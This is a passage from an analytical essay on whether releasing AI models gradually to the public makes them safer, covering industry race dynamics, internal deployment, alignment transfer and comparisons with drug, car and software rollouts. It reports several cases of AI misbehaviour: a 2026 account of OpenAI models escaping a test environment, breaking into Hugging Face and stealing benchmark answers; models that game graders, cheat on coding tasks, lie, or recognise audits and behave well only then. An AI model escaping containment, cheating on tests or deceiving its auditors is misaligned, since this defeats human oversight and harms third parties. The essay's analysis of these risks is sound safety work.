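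Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. For hacking at the level of Mythos Preview, it lasted about five months, if the American developer's report about Zhipu's model is right. She also limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

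### How rivals responded to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's rivals sped up after its release. Google had had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, since 2021 but had not released it to the general public. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January that the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when it released AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot a day later, although testers in India had already complained about it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

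The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also rose, from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to about $400 billion in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. ChatGPT was not the only cause, because the models kept improving and this gave companies new reasons to invest.

There is some evidence that testing suffered. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess its newest models, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true, but automation doesn't help much with a danger that takes a person two months of experimenting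 to find.

This drawback of release comes specifically from the number of users. The model behind ChatGPT belonged to a series that OpenAI had finished training in early 2022, and programmers could already use closely related models. Google declared a code red only over ChatGPT, which a million people had signed up for in five days. OpenAI would have learned a good deal about the model's faults from a release to 10,000 people, without showing every competitor how large the market was.

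On the other hand, several companies had similar models, and one of them would presumably have launched a popular chatbot eventually. If that would have happened in mid-2023, ChatGPT brought the race forward by about half a year. Nobody can know the real figure, but it is probably closer to months than to decades.

### Two attempts to hold back

Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who said that in May 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT". Anthropic explained in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had decided to use the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to offer Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, once the gap between the model and what the public already had was smaller.

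So the delay lasted until a competitor released a chatbot, and it may not even have slowed that competitor down. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) reports that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that account is right, Anthropic's model sped up the race even while it was private.

Safe Superintelligence planned to wait much longer before release. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in 2024 with "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that the company would very likely keep everything it builds before then internal.

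Sutskever has since moved towards OpenAI's position. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He argued that very powerful AI is hard to imagine, and that people understand it far better when they see it than when they read an essay about it. He also gave the practical reason that superintelligence might take a long time to arrive. He said his company would have released its product gradually even under the original plan.

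His change of mind deserves some weight because he had founded a company on the opposite plan. But his main reason supports letting people see powerful AI, and it doesn't settle whether hundreds of millions of people need to use it within weeks.

### Amodei and Altman agree to slow down

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By September he had written that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

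Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier". Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees so that they could check safety procedures and report incidents, and Altman made the same promise. A few days later, he said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it.

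This is consistent with his support for early release, because a company can build more slowly and still release what it builds without much delay. That combination would best fit the argument for a gradual transition, since the public would see each step soon after it happened and have longer to adjust before the next. But the agreement implies that releasing models step by step hasn't, on its own, kept progress at a pace society can manage.

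The two companies may find it hard to act on what they said. Berkowitz points to the money at stake and each company's doubts about what the others will do. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiver from the American government because competitors that agree to slow down could break competition law. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Whatever Amodei's motives are, Palihapitiya has a point about the risk, because a slowdown that binds only newcomers would protect the leading companies.

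### What happens to a model that nobody releases

A model can do harm without leaving the company that built it. Stix and colleagues expect "internal deployment", where a system is available only within the organisation that developed it, to become more common. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, and selling it would help competitors catch up.

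They identify several ways in which internal use could be riskier than public use:

- **Safeguards:** The developer may use the model before adding the restrictions that customers get. Since safeguards often make a model less capable, staff may prefer to work without them.
- **Permissions:** The model may have access to the company's code, computers and training data, and perhaps to the systems that monitor it.
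- **Incentives:** A model that embarrasses its developer in public costs it customers. If the same thing happens in-house, the pressure to fix it is weaker.
- **Outside scrutiny:** Journalists, researchers and regulators can't examine a model they don't know about.

In the view of Stix and colleagues, the most serious danger is that a company might have a model help design its successor while that model secretly pursues its own aims. The model could pass on its faults, and each generation could make them harder to find. Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is speculative, because companies reveal little about what they run internally. They recommend that developers test for such scheming before internal use, limit which staff can use a model and for what, and share key information with the government.

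Public release does help with the last of the four problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often make improvements once faults become public, whereas outsiders don't see the faults that appear in internal use. Most legal duties also begin only when a company releases a system to others. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy but a weaker one for mass release, because inspectors with access to the company could also provide scrutiny.

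### The intrusion into Hugging Face

This worry became real in July 2026. The model-sharing company Hugging Face announced on the 16th that an AI agent had broken into its internal systems, but it didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block this to measure the most they could do. The models had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program, used it to get into OpenAI's research network, and moved through the network to a computer with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might have the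 answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and further flaws, and took the answers from its database.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable prototype, since deactivated, that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. OpenAI also found that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts at other services during the incident. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

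TechSpot reports that some security researchers blame human error in setting up the test environment. The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack* criticizes OpenAI's first account as contradictory and questions how the models got out of an environment that the company called highly isolated. Better isolation might well have prevented the intrusion, but bad configuration wasn't the only cause, because the models also looked for a way out and used it without being asked.

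The incident supports the view that withholding a model doesn't make it safe, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have released the model sooner. The risk came from building and testing a capable model without containing it properly, and developers face that risk whether or not they plan to release the model. They have to run dangerous tests on any powerful model, and a company that releases new models every few months has to run them more often. Public use of GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't given enough warning, because the public version had safeguards that the tested version lacked.

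### Do defenders need broad access?

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a different lesson in a statement that OpenAI published with its own account. He said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that it would be "solved in the open, collaboratively, with broad access to AI" for all defenders.

His company's experience supports part of this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. When they submitted the attacker's commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and they did not have to send any stolen passwords outside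 the company.

Hugging Face had ordinary access to the hosted models but couldn't use them when it needed them. OpenAI's argument from power has the same weakness.

But the case doesn't show that everyone needs unrestricted access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders after the attack, and if it had done so beforehand, the safeguards might not have hindered Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face said its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised having a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. Reading a log of an attack is also easier than devising the attack, so the defenders managed with a model that was presumably weaker than the attackers'. For this kind of work, broad access to somewhat older models may be enough.

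Siddharth Yadav points out in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* that vetted-access programmes such as Project Glasswing work by invitation and barely reach poorer countries. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever was publicly available, so Yadav thinks most countries should build their defences on open models. This is probably sound advice for a hospital that can't wait for an invitation, but it works only if the hospital has people who can run the model.

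Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, as do many of those who took up his argument. His company's business depends on people sharing models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run AI models, formed an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models, and adds that the American government had required companies to restrict their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. These interests don't make Delangue wrong about defenders, but "every defender, everywhere" would in practice include anyone who claims to be one. If a small hospital can download a model without being vetted, so can the people attacking the hospital.

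## Do lessons from today's systems carry over to more capable ones?

The last of the six premises is that lessons from one model help developers make the next one safe. If they don't, releasing a chatbot to the public may still improve that chatbot, but it does little for the safety of the more powerful systems OpenAI says it is preparing for.

### The continuity assumption

OpenAI's argument assumes that each system is similar enough to the last that lessons about faults and remedies still apply. The developer must be able to find and correct known faults in the new model much as it did in the old one. Any new faults must be few, or mild enough that the developer can fix them after release.

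Lessons from today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones, even if AI improves smoothly. Suppose taking over a company's network requires 20 steps in a row, and a model that fails at any step gets caught. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the attack less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 97% it succeeds 54% of the time. Somebody who had watched only the first model would have learned little about stopping one that succeeds more often than not.

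In its 2025 statement in favour of the continuous view, OpenAI warned that lessons from one model or training method are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It gave this as a reason not to assume that current training methods produce aligned models by default. OpenAI was then moving to a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, so the warning already applied to its own products.

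### Large steps and small ones

Robert Trager argues that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. But he told Nolan that OpenAI's case that each system differs little from the last "doesn't seem quite to be convincing".

Some of the jumps in capability between models have been large. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 such attacks. OpenAI's long-running model of 2026 kept trying where earlier models had stopped, and OpenAI found that tests meant for shorter tasks had therefore missed its faults.

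In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator TheZvi supports iterative deployment for now. He counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the releases that felt like jumps, and he thinks the new abilities from a later jump could well both stop safeguards from working and make their failure more dangerous. He therefore thinks a developer has to use iterative deployment partly "to figure out when to stop".

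A developer could make the steps in capability between releases smaller. Willison quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who suggested in 2023 that the company could release successive checkpoints of one training run instead of infrequent major upgrades. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, so each would be only slightly better than the one before.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives some idea of what this would achieve. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. During such a run, a grader scores the model's answers. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided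 more with the grader.

So a developer that checked an early version and assumed later ones would behave the same way would have been wrong, even if each step was small. If it had repeated the measurement at each checkpoint, it could have seen the change coming, which gives Brockman's view some support. Ordinary users probably wouldn't have seen it, because the grader usually rewards much the same behaviour that users want. The researchers had to create cases where the two conflicted to find out which the model would follow. They also studied a single run without the safety training released models get, so the result may not hold for products.

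### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that learning from one system to the next can fail for more ordinary reasons than a sudden jump. His essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues roughly as follows:

1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, and keep fixing it until it works.
2. If that is enough to align AI, humanity probably survives. Companies will do it anyway, because customers complain about faults and engineers fix the ones they can see.
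3. So if AI does kill everyone, it will probably be because this process failed.
4. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore work mainly on cases in which it fails.

These four steps are about where extra research would help most, and don't show that failure is likely. Somebody who thinks trial and error has a 95% chance of working could accept all four. Wentworth puts the chance that trial and error will fail for AGI close to 100%, but he gives separate reasons for that.

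Wentworth argues that feedback can hide problems from the designer. He imagines a software company that pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. They can do this by fixing the errors or by stopping the program from reporting them. He thinks training on human feedback works similarly, since it removes the faults people notice and favours the ones they overlook. The developer can't correct faults it doesn't see, so a later disaster may come without warning.

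If new models closely resemble old ones, what the developer learned from the old ones is more useful, but the new models may also inherit faults the developer never found.

Readers objected that trial and error can partly work, and that feedback that fixes some problems and hides others might still be good enough. Wentworth answered that these middle cases are too rare to matter, but he supported this with intuition and analogies rather than evidence. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users looks like a middle case, because users' ratings probably helped cause the fault and their complaints then helped expose it.

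Trial and error also fails when nobody thinks to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and publishes the plans, without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing whether the generator produces power wouldn't reveal the danger. Giving it to millions of people eventually would, because one of them would try to make a bomb, but by then everyone would have the plans.

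His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly while it slowly poisoned people. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to show the full harm. But workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and companies went on selling it. Some of the delay in acting came from people ignoring a warning, and having more users would not have prevented that.

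### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* that trial and error can't solve the most important part of the problem. He reasons that at some level of ability, an AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake, so the first system that could do this would have to be safe already.

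Developers have to train an AI system while its abilities are harmless and rely on its good behaviour lasting when they become dangerous, because they can't make a dangerously capable system safe by letting it attempt dangerous things and penalising the bad outcomes. That behaviour may not last, because a more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked. New problems may appear, and old ones that a patch had suppressed may return.

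Yudkowsky uses the example of an AI deceiving its developers to show how many problems might appear late. An AI has to be fairly capable before it can deliberately behave well to mislead them. If we assume, for lack of better information, that this problem emerges about halfway through the sequence of problems, then about half of all problems will first appear when the AI may already be deceiving the people looking for them. Others may not appear until the AI has a real opportunity to get rid of its programmers.

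Yudkowsky grants that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and he thinks people would work out a solution if they had a century and unlimited attempts. But he argues that they can't practise the last step, because a realistic rehearsal would be as dangerous as the real thing.

Engineers sometimes succeed at a step they can't fully rehearse. NASA practised unfolding the James Webb Space Telescope's sunshield on Earth, but could not do so in weightlessness, and no astronaut could have reached the telescope to repair it. The engineers understood the physics well enough to know how conditions in space would differ, and the sunshield opened correctly on the first attempt in January 2022. AI developers have no comparable theory, and their systems may also behave better when they recognise a test.

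Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing if a single system goes from harmless to unstoppable. If dangerous abilities arrive piecemeal, developers may first see failures that are serious but survivable, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Such failures would help only if they came early enough and led developers to change course. Nobody can say in advance which system will be the critical one, so a developer can't plan to follow its usual routine and stop just before that system.

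Wide release offers no protection at this last step, because a system that is dangerous as soon as it runs can do damage from inside the company before the public has used it.

### Raising the stakes gradually

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* replies that developers only have to handle one small change at a time, such as from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then to GPT-5.5, so the methods used to align GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. The essay adds that the sharp gain in capabilities Yudkowsky expects had not happened yet, even though developers were already using AI heavily in their own research.

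This is a good answer to the claim that old lessons are useless, but only if the developer can tell after each step whether anything has gone wrong. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of defeating the existing safeguards. Over ten models, the chance of at least one failure is 40%. If the developer catches and repairs nine failures in ten, the chance that at least one goes unrepaired falls to about 5%. But if one of the ten steps is critical, meaning that catching a failure afterwards is too late, that step alone still carries a 5% risk. Smaller steps might lower that risk, but more practice at repairing models afterwards would not.

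One commenter on the essay doubted that developers could keep up if a model were working against them. Developers would be making an opponent slightly more intelligent each time and hoping it did nothing drastic before they updated their defences. The commenter cited o3, which had a reputation for lying, as a worrying sign. Later models improved on o3, so OpenAI was able to recover from that misstep.

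Developers can also practise on parts of the problem, for example by training a model to have bad aims and seeing whether colleagues can detect them. Yudkowsky accepts that producing problems early can help, but says developers would have to predict the right ones, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still work on the more powerful system, and he doubts they can do all of that. This kind of practice also depends on access to a model's training and internal workings, so having millions of ordinary users adds little to it.

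### Putting up bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* concedes that developers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to know beforehand whether their training will work. It proposes that they concentrate on catching failures. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. For AI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts, the process would be as follows:

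1. The developer trains a model to be helpful, harmless and honest with existing methods.
2. At several points, it audits the model in many largely independent ways, for instance by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If an audit turns up a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, such as a badly designed reward or poorly labelled data.
4. It goes back to an earlier stage of training, changes what seems to have caused the problem and tries again.
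5. When the audits find nothing more, it begins to release the model inside and outside the company, and keeps monitoring it. A serious warning sends the developer back to step 3.

This approach can work even when a new model differs so much from earlier ones that old remedies fail, as long as the developer notices. Anthropic had already used a simple form of it on Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found the model cheating on programming tasks, and partly corrected this by changing the training. Monitoring after release is only a secondary bumper, because Anthropic wants the audits to catch most problems first.

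Anthropic's main assumption is that at least one method would expose a dangerous model before it could do irreparable harm. It thinks that about half a dozen good methods would be enough. If six methods each missed 40% of misaligned models and failed independently, together they would miss only 0.4%. But if one misaligned model in ten could recognise every audit and behave well during it, the six methods would miss at least 10% of misaligned models.

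Anthropic acknowledges that repeating the process creates another risk. The developer rejects each model that fails an audit, so the one that finally passes may be safe or may just be good at passing audits. The table shows the chance that the passing model is misaligned, assuming that attempts are independent and aligned models always pass.

| | Audits miss 0.4% of misaligned models | Audits miss 10% |
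|---|---|---|
| Half of all attempts produce an aligned model | 0.4% | 9% |
| One attempt in 20 does | 7% | 66% |

Good audits are therefore much less reassuring if alignment is hard. The attempts also aren't independent in practice. A developer that finds the real cause of a fault improves its chances on the next attempt, while one that only trains away the symptom may teach the model to avoid detection. Anthropic thinks excellent bumpers might hold up through thousands of attempts, but that an unlucky developer with only two or three bumpers could fail after a few.

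Anthropic expects the bumpers method to become less reliable once models are substantially better than people at reasoning, especially about AI safety. It hopes that human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. So the method could give researchers better tools by the time they reach the systems Yudkowsky worries about, but it doesn't show how to make the first of those systems safe.

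Another commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argued that Anthropic's confidence in its models relied substantially on evidence that they lacked the abilities needed to hide bad aims, and that this evidence was already becoming less reliable as the models improved.

### How far does alignment training carry over?

The value of fixes learned from public use also depends on how far alignment training changes a model's behaviour in situations the training didn't include. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

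Less direct training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

The obvious way to fix a fault that users report is to train the model on their conversations and others like them, but this is the kind of training that carried over badly in this study. The developer may not notice, because it will probably test the fix on similar conversations. OpenAI's 2023 defence against jailbreaks had a comparable weakness, because it mostly blocked the particular prompts that users shared.

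A report is more useful if it helps the developer work out what the model failed to understand. One puzzling conversation might be enough, and 10,000 more like it might add little. This weakens the case for very large numbers of users, although a developer may need many reports before it takes the fault seriously.

Kutasov and colleagues' findings are about transfer between situations within one model, which is easier than transfer to a more capable successor. A developer usually has to train the successor to behave well again. It can reuse its training material, methods and old tests, then check whether they still work. This seems to go reasonably well for known faults, since known jailbreaks generally succeed less often on newer models in the same family.

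Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, and an interpretability team has some reason to stress the limits of other methods. But the team can also examine the models closely, and it was judging its own company's training.

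The two accounts are compatible. Some training carries over and much of it doesn't, and a developer may not know whether its own will until the model meets something new. Public use exposes a model to many new situations, so it can reveal that a fix is narrow sooner than the developer's own tests would, if users can recognise the fault. But it can't expose today's model to situations that only a more capable one will face, such as a real chance to disable the system that monitors it.

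## What lies between holding a system back and giving it to everyone?

Like AI developers, makers of medicines, cars and ordinary software can't find every fault before people use a product. But each of these industries has ways of adding users in steps, so they seldom have to choose between keeping a product in the laboratory and giving it to everyone at once. Each method depends on a feature of the product that AI may not share.

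### Medicines

In the United States, a company normally has to test a new drug on people in three phases before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes phase 1 as a test of safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000. Once the drug is on sale, larger studies may follow, and doctors continue to report side effects.

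Trials of this size still miss a lot. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, the FDA later issued a public safety notice or its strongest kind of warning, or the maker withdrew the drug. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. This supports OpenAI's premise that some faults appear only in real use, since drug makers test for far longer than AI developers do. Only three of the events were withdrawals, so doctors could usually manage the problem once they knew about it.

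Use by millions of people doesn't reliably reveal a fault. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and some 80 million people had taken it by the time the company withdrew it in 2004. The decisive evidence came from a 2,586-person trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Among those who took Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 of those who took a placebo. Heart attacks are common among older people, so doctors had little reason to suspect a painkiller when a patient had one. Researchers led by the FDA's David Graham later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

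Wide use of Vioxx did produce useful data, since Graham's team worked from the records of a large health insurer. Those records became informative when somebody compared people who took Vioxx with similar people who didn't. An earlier warning came in 2000, when a trial found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but Merck argued that the other drug protected the heart.

Unlike a drug maker, which names the disease it wants to treat, a chatbot's developer can't list its product's uses in advance. Developers also replace their models every few months, whereas the drug on sale is the one that was tested. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. A developer could still test in stages as drug makers do, but faster, by giving a new model to 10,000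 randomly chosen users for a month and comparing them with everyone else before releasing it more widely.

### Cars

Drug trials work because a few thousand patients are enough to show whether a drug helps. For self-driving cars, even the equivalent of a phase 3 trial would be impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research institute RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car had the same death rate r, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and a single death would mean driving further.

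The same formula applies to Altman's remark that AI deployment "has all gone quite well so far". If AI carried a constant yearly risk of catastrophe, it would take about 3,000 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below one in 1,000. The four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's launch are evidence that AI isn't causing them all the time, but very little evidence about rarer ones.

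In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

Self-driving cars probably offer the best argument for early release from any other industry, but the argument depends on what the new product replaces. A slightly safer car replaces a more dangerous human driver on every mile it drives, so releasing it reduces harm from the first day. A chatbot that answers medical questions might be judged in the same way, against the search engine or guesswork that people would otherwise use. But a model that writes working cyberattacks for beginners replaces nothing that was already doing as much harm. A general-purpose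 system therefore has no overall rate of existing harm to improve on.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has expanded city by city. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In a new city, it usually starts with trained staff behind the wheel, then carries its own employees without a driver, and then opens to the public. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. Because the cars had driven only about a fifth of the distance in RAND's calculation, the study provided much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

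Waymo's gradual expansion works partly because people outside the company record crashes in police reports and insurance claims. Somebody who acts on bad advice from a chatbot usually leaves no such record. Waymo can also pause naturally between cities. An AI developer could create similar pauses by opening a model to one language, profession or type of task at a time, though it would miss some of the unexpected uses that make public release informative.

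### Ordinary software

Of the three industries, software offers the closest comparison to a hosted model. Engineers often release an update to perhaps 1% of users first and compare those users' error rate with everyone else's. If errors rise above a set limit, a program restores the old version.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once instead of releasing it in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and people had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike sent these updates quickly because they help computers recognise new attacks, and a delay leaves customers exposed. It still decided to release them in stages from then on.

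Automatic rollback needs a metric that gets worse when something goes wrong. A crash affects such a metric immediately. But when OpenAI tested an update that made ChatGPT more flattering on a small share of users in 2025, the metrics it was tracking improved, so they would not have triggered a rollback.

### Testing a finished product

In all three industries, the developer makes a product, somebody evaluates it, and the developer then either sells it or does more work on it. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that this approach can't be relied on for advanced AI. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports one of his two objections fairly well.

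He argues that examining a finished AI system doesn't reliably show how it will behave later. One of his examples comes from simulated evolution. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that reproduced faster. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it, while still reproducing as before outside it. They had no intelligence or intentions, so selection alone produced this behaviour. Pills don't behave differently when tested, and cars do so only if their makers deliberately program them to.

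A model sees fewer signs of a test in real use, but one that misbehaves only when it has a chance to gain something important will still behave well when a hundred million people ask it for recipes.

Korzekwa's other objection is that AI can do serious damage during development, before there is any product to release. More than three years after he wrote this, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A rule that applies only at public release would have come too late to prevent that. He still thinks product rules may be useful alongside others, especially early on.

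### Did the public agree to take part?

A clinical trial also needs its participants' consent. In a 2023 piece in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagined a drug company that answers concerns about a drug's known safety problems by praising "gradual iterative deployment". He wrote that nobody would take the company seriously, and asked why OpenAI is allowed to test its products on the public. He wants AI companies to run controlled experiments on informed volunteers first.

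Mizrahi goes too far when he calls iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure", since OpenAI has found and fixed some faults this way. Controlled trials don't prove that a product is safe either, since 71 of the 222 drugs later received warnings. But his complaint about consent doesn't depend on how well iterative deployment works. Although people choose to open ChatGPT, they can't weigh risks that OpenAI hasn't measured, and a company that an AI agent breaks into never chose to take part.

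Individual consent is hard to get when a technology affects a whole society. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2016) therefore proposed a broader test in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. If people can learn a technology's effects only by introducing it, then introducing it is an experiment on society, and they should ask whether that experiment is acceptable. He listed 16 conditions under four principles:

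- To avoid harm, there should be no other reasonable way to learn the same thing. Somebody should monitor the risks while protecting privacy, and those in charge should be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and avoid undermining society's resilience.
- To do good, the experiment should have likely social benefits, and it should be clear who is responsible for what.
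- To respect people's autonomy, the organisers should inform them, let them influence the experiment and let them leave it. Democratically legitimate bodies should approve it.
- To be just, the experiment should exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or particularly benefit them. It should distribute hazards and benefits fairly, and any harm should be reversible or lead to compensation.

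ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 satisfied some of these conditions. Social benefits were likely, OpenAI could monitor the system and switch it off, and it warned users that answers might be wrong. Users could stop using ChatGPT whenever they liked.

ChatGPT's launch did badly on deliberate scaling, because far more people used it than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI could also have learned much of what it learned from the launch in other ways, since a few thousand consenting users could have revealed several of the faults found later. No democratic body approved the launch. Teenagers could use ChatGPT from early on, but OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until September 2025. Compensation has so far been left to the courts.

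Few successful technologies would have met all 16 conditions, and the smartphone certainly wouldn't have. So ChatGPT's failure to meet some of them doesn't show that OpenAI should have withheld it. The list is more useful for finding what a developer could easily improve. A waiting list would have controlled how fast the number of users grew, and stricter age checks would have protected some of the most vulnerable users. Neither would have stopped OpenAI from learning from the public. Democratic approval is the only condition a company can't meet by itself.

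### What each compromise gives up

AI developers already use several arrangements between secrecy and a general release. They can combine them, and each sacrifices something different.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer widens access in steps and can stop after each one | Speed, and any faults that only later groups would reveal |
| Trusted access | Only vetted people or organisations get the riskier abilities | Help from capable people whom nobody thought to vet |
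| Delayed release of weights | The developer hosts the model first and publishes its weights later | Outsiders' independence from the developer during the delay |
| Sandbox | People try the system in an isolated environment or under a regulator's supervision | Some of the variety and realism of ordinary use |
| Safety case | The developer has to argue that the system is safe in a particular setting before using it there | Time, and the work of skilled evaluators |

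OpenAI used a staged release for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. At the Trump administration's request, it offered the model only to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI called this a temporary step towards broader availability "in the coming weeks" and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

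It announced the next stage before anyone could know the results of the first. A stage protects people only if bad results can stop the next one. In large drug trials, an independent committee often reviews the data during the trial and can recommend stopping. A staged AI release would be more convincing if the developer published in advance which results would stop it and let someone outside the company judge whether they had occurred.

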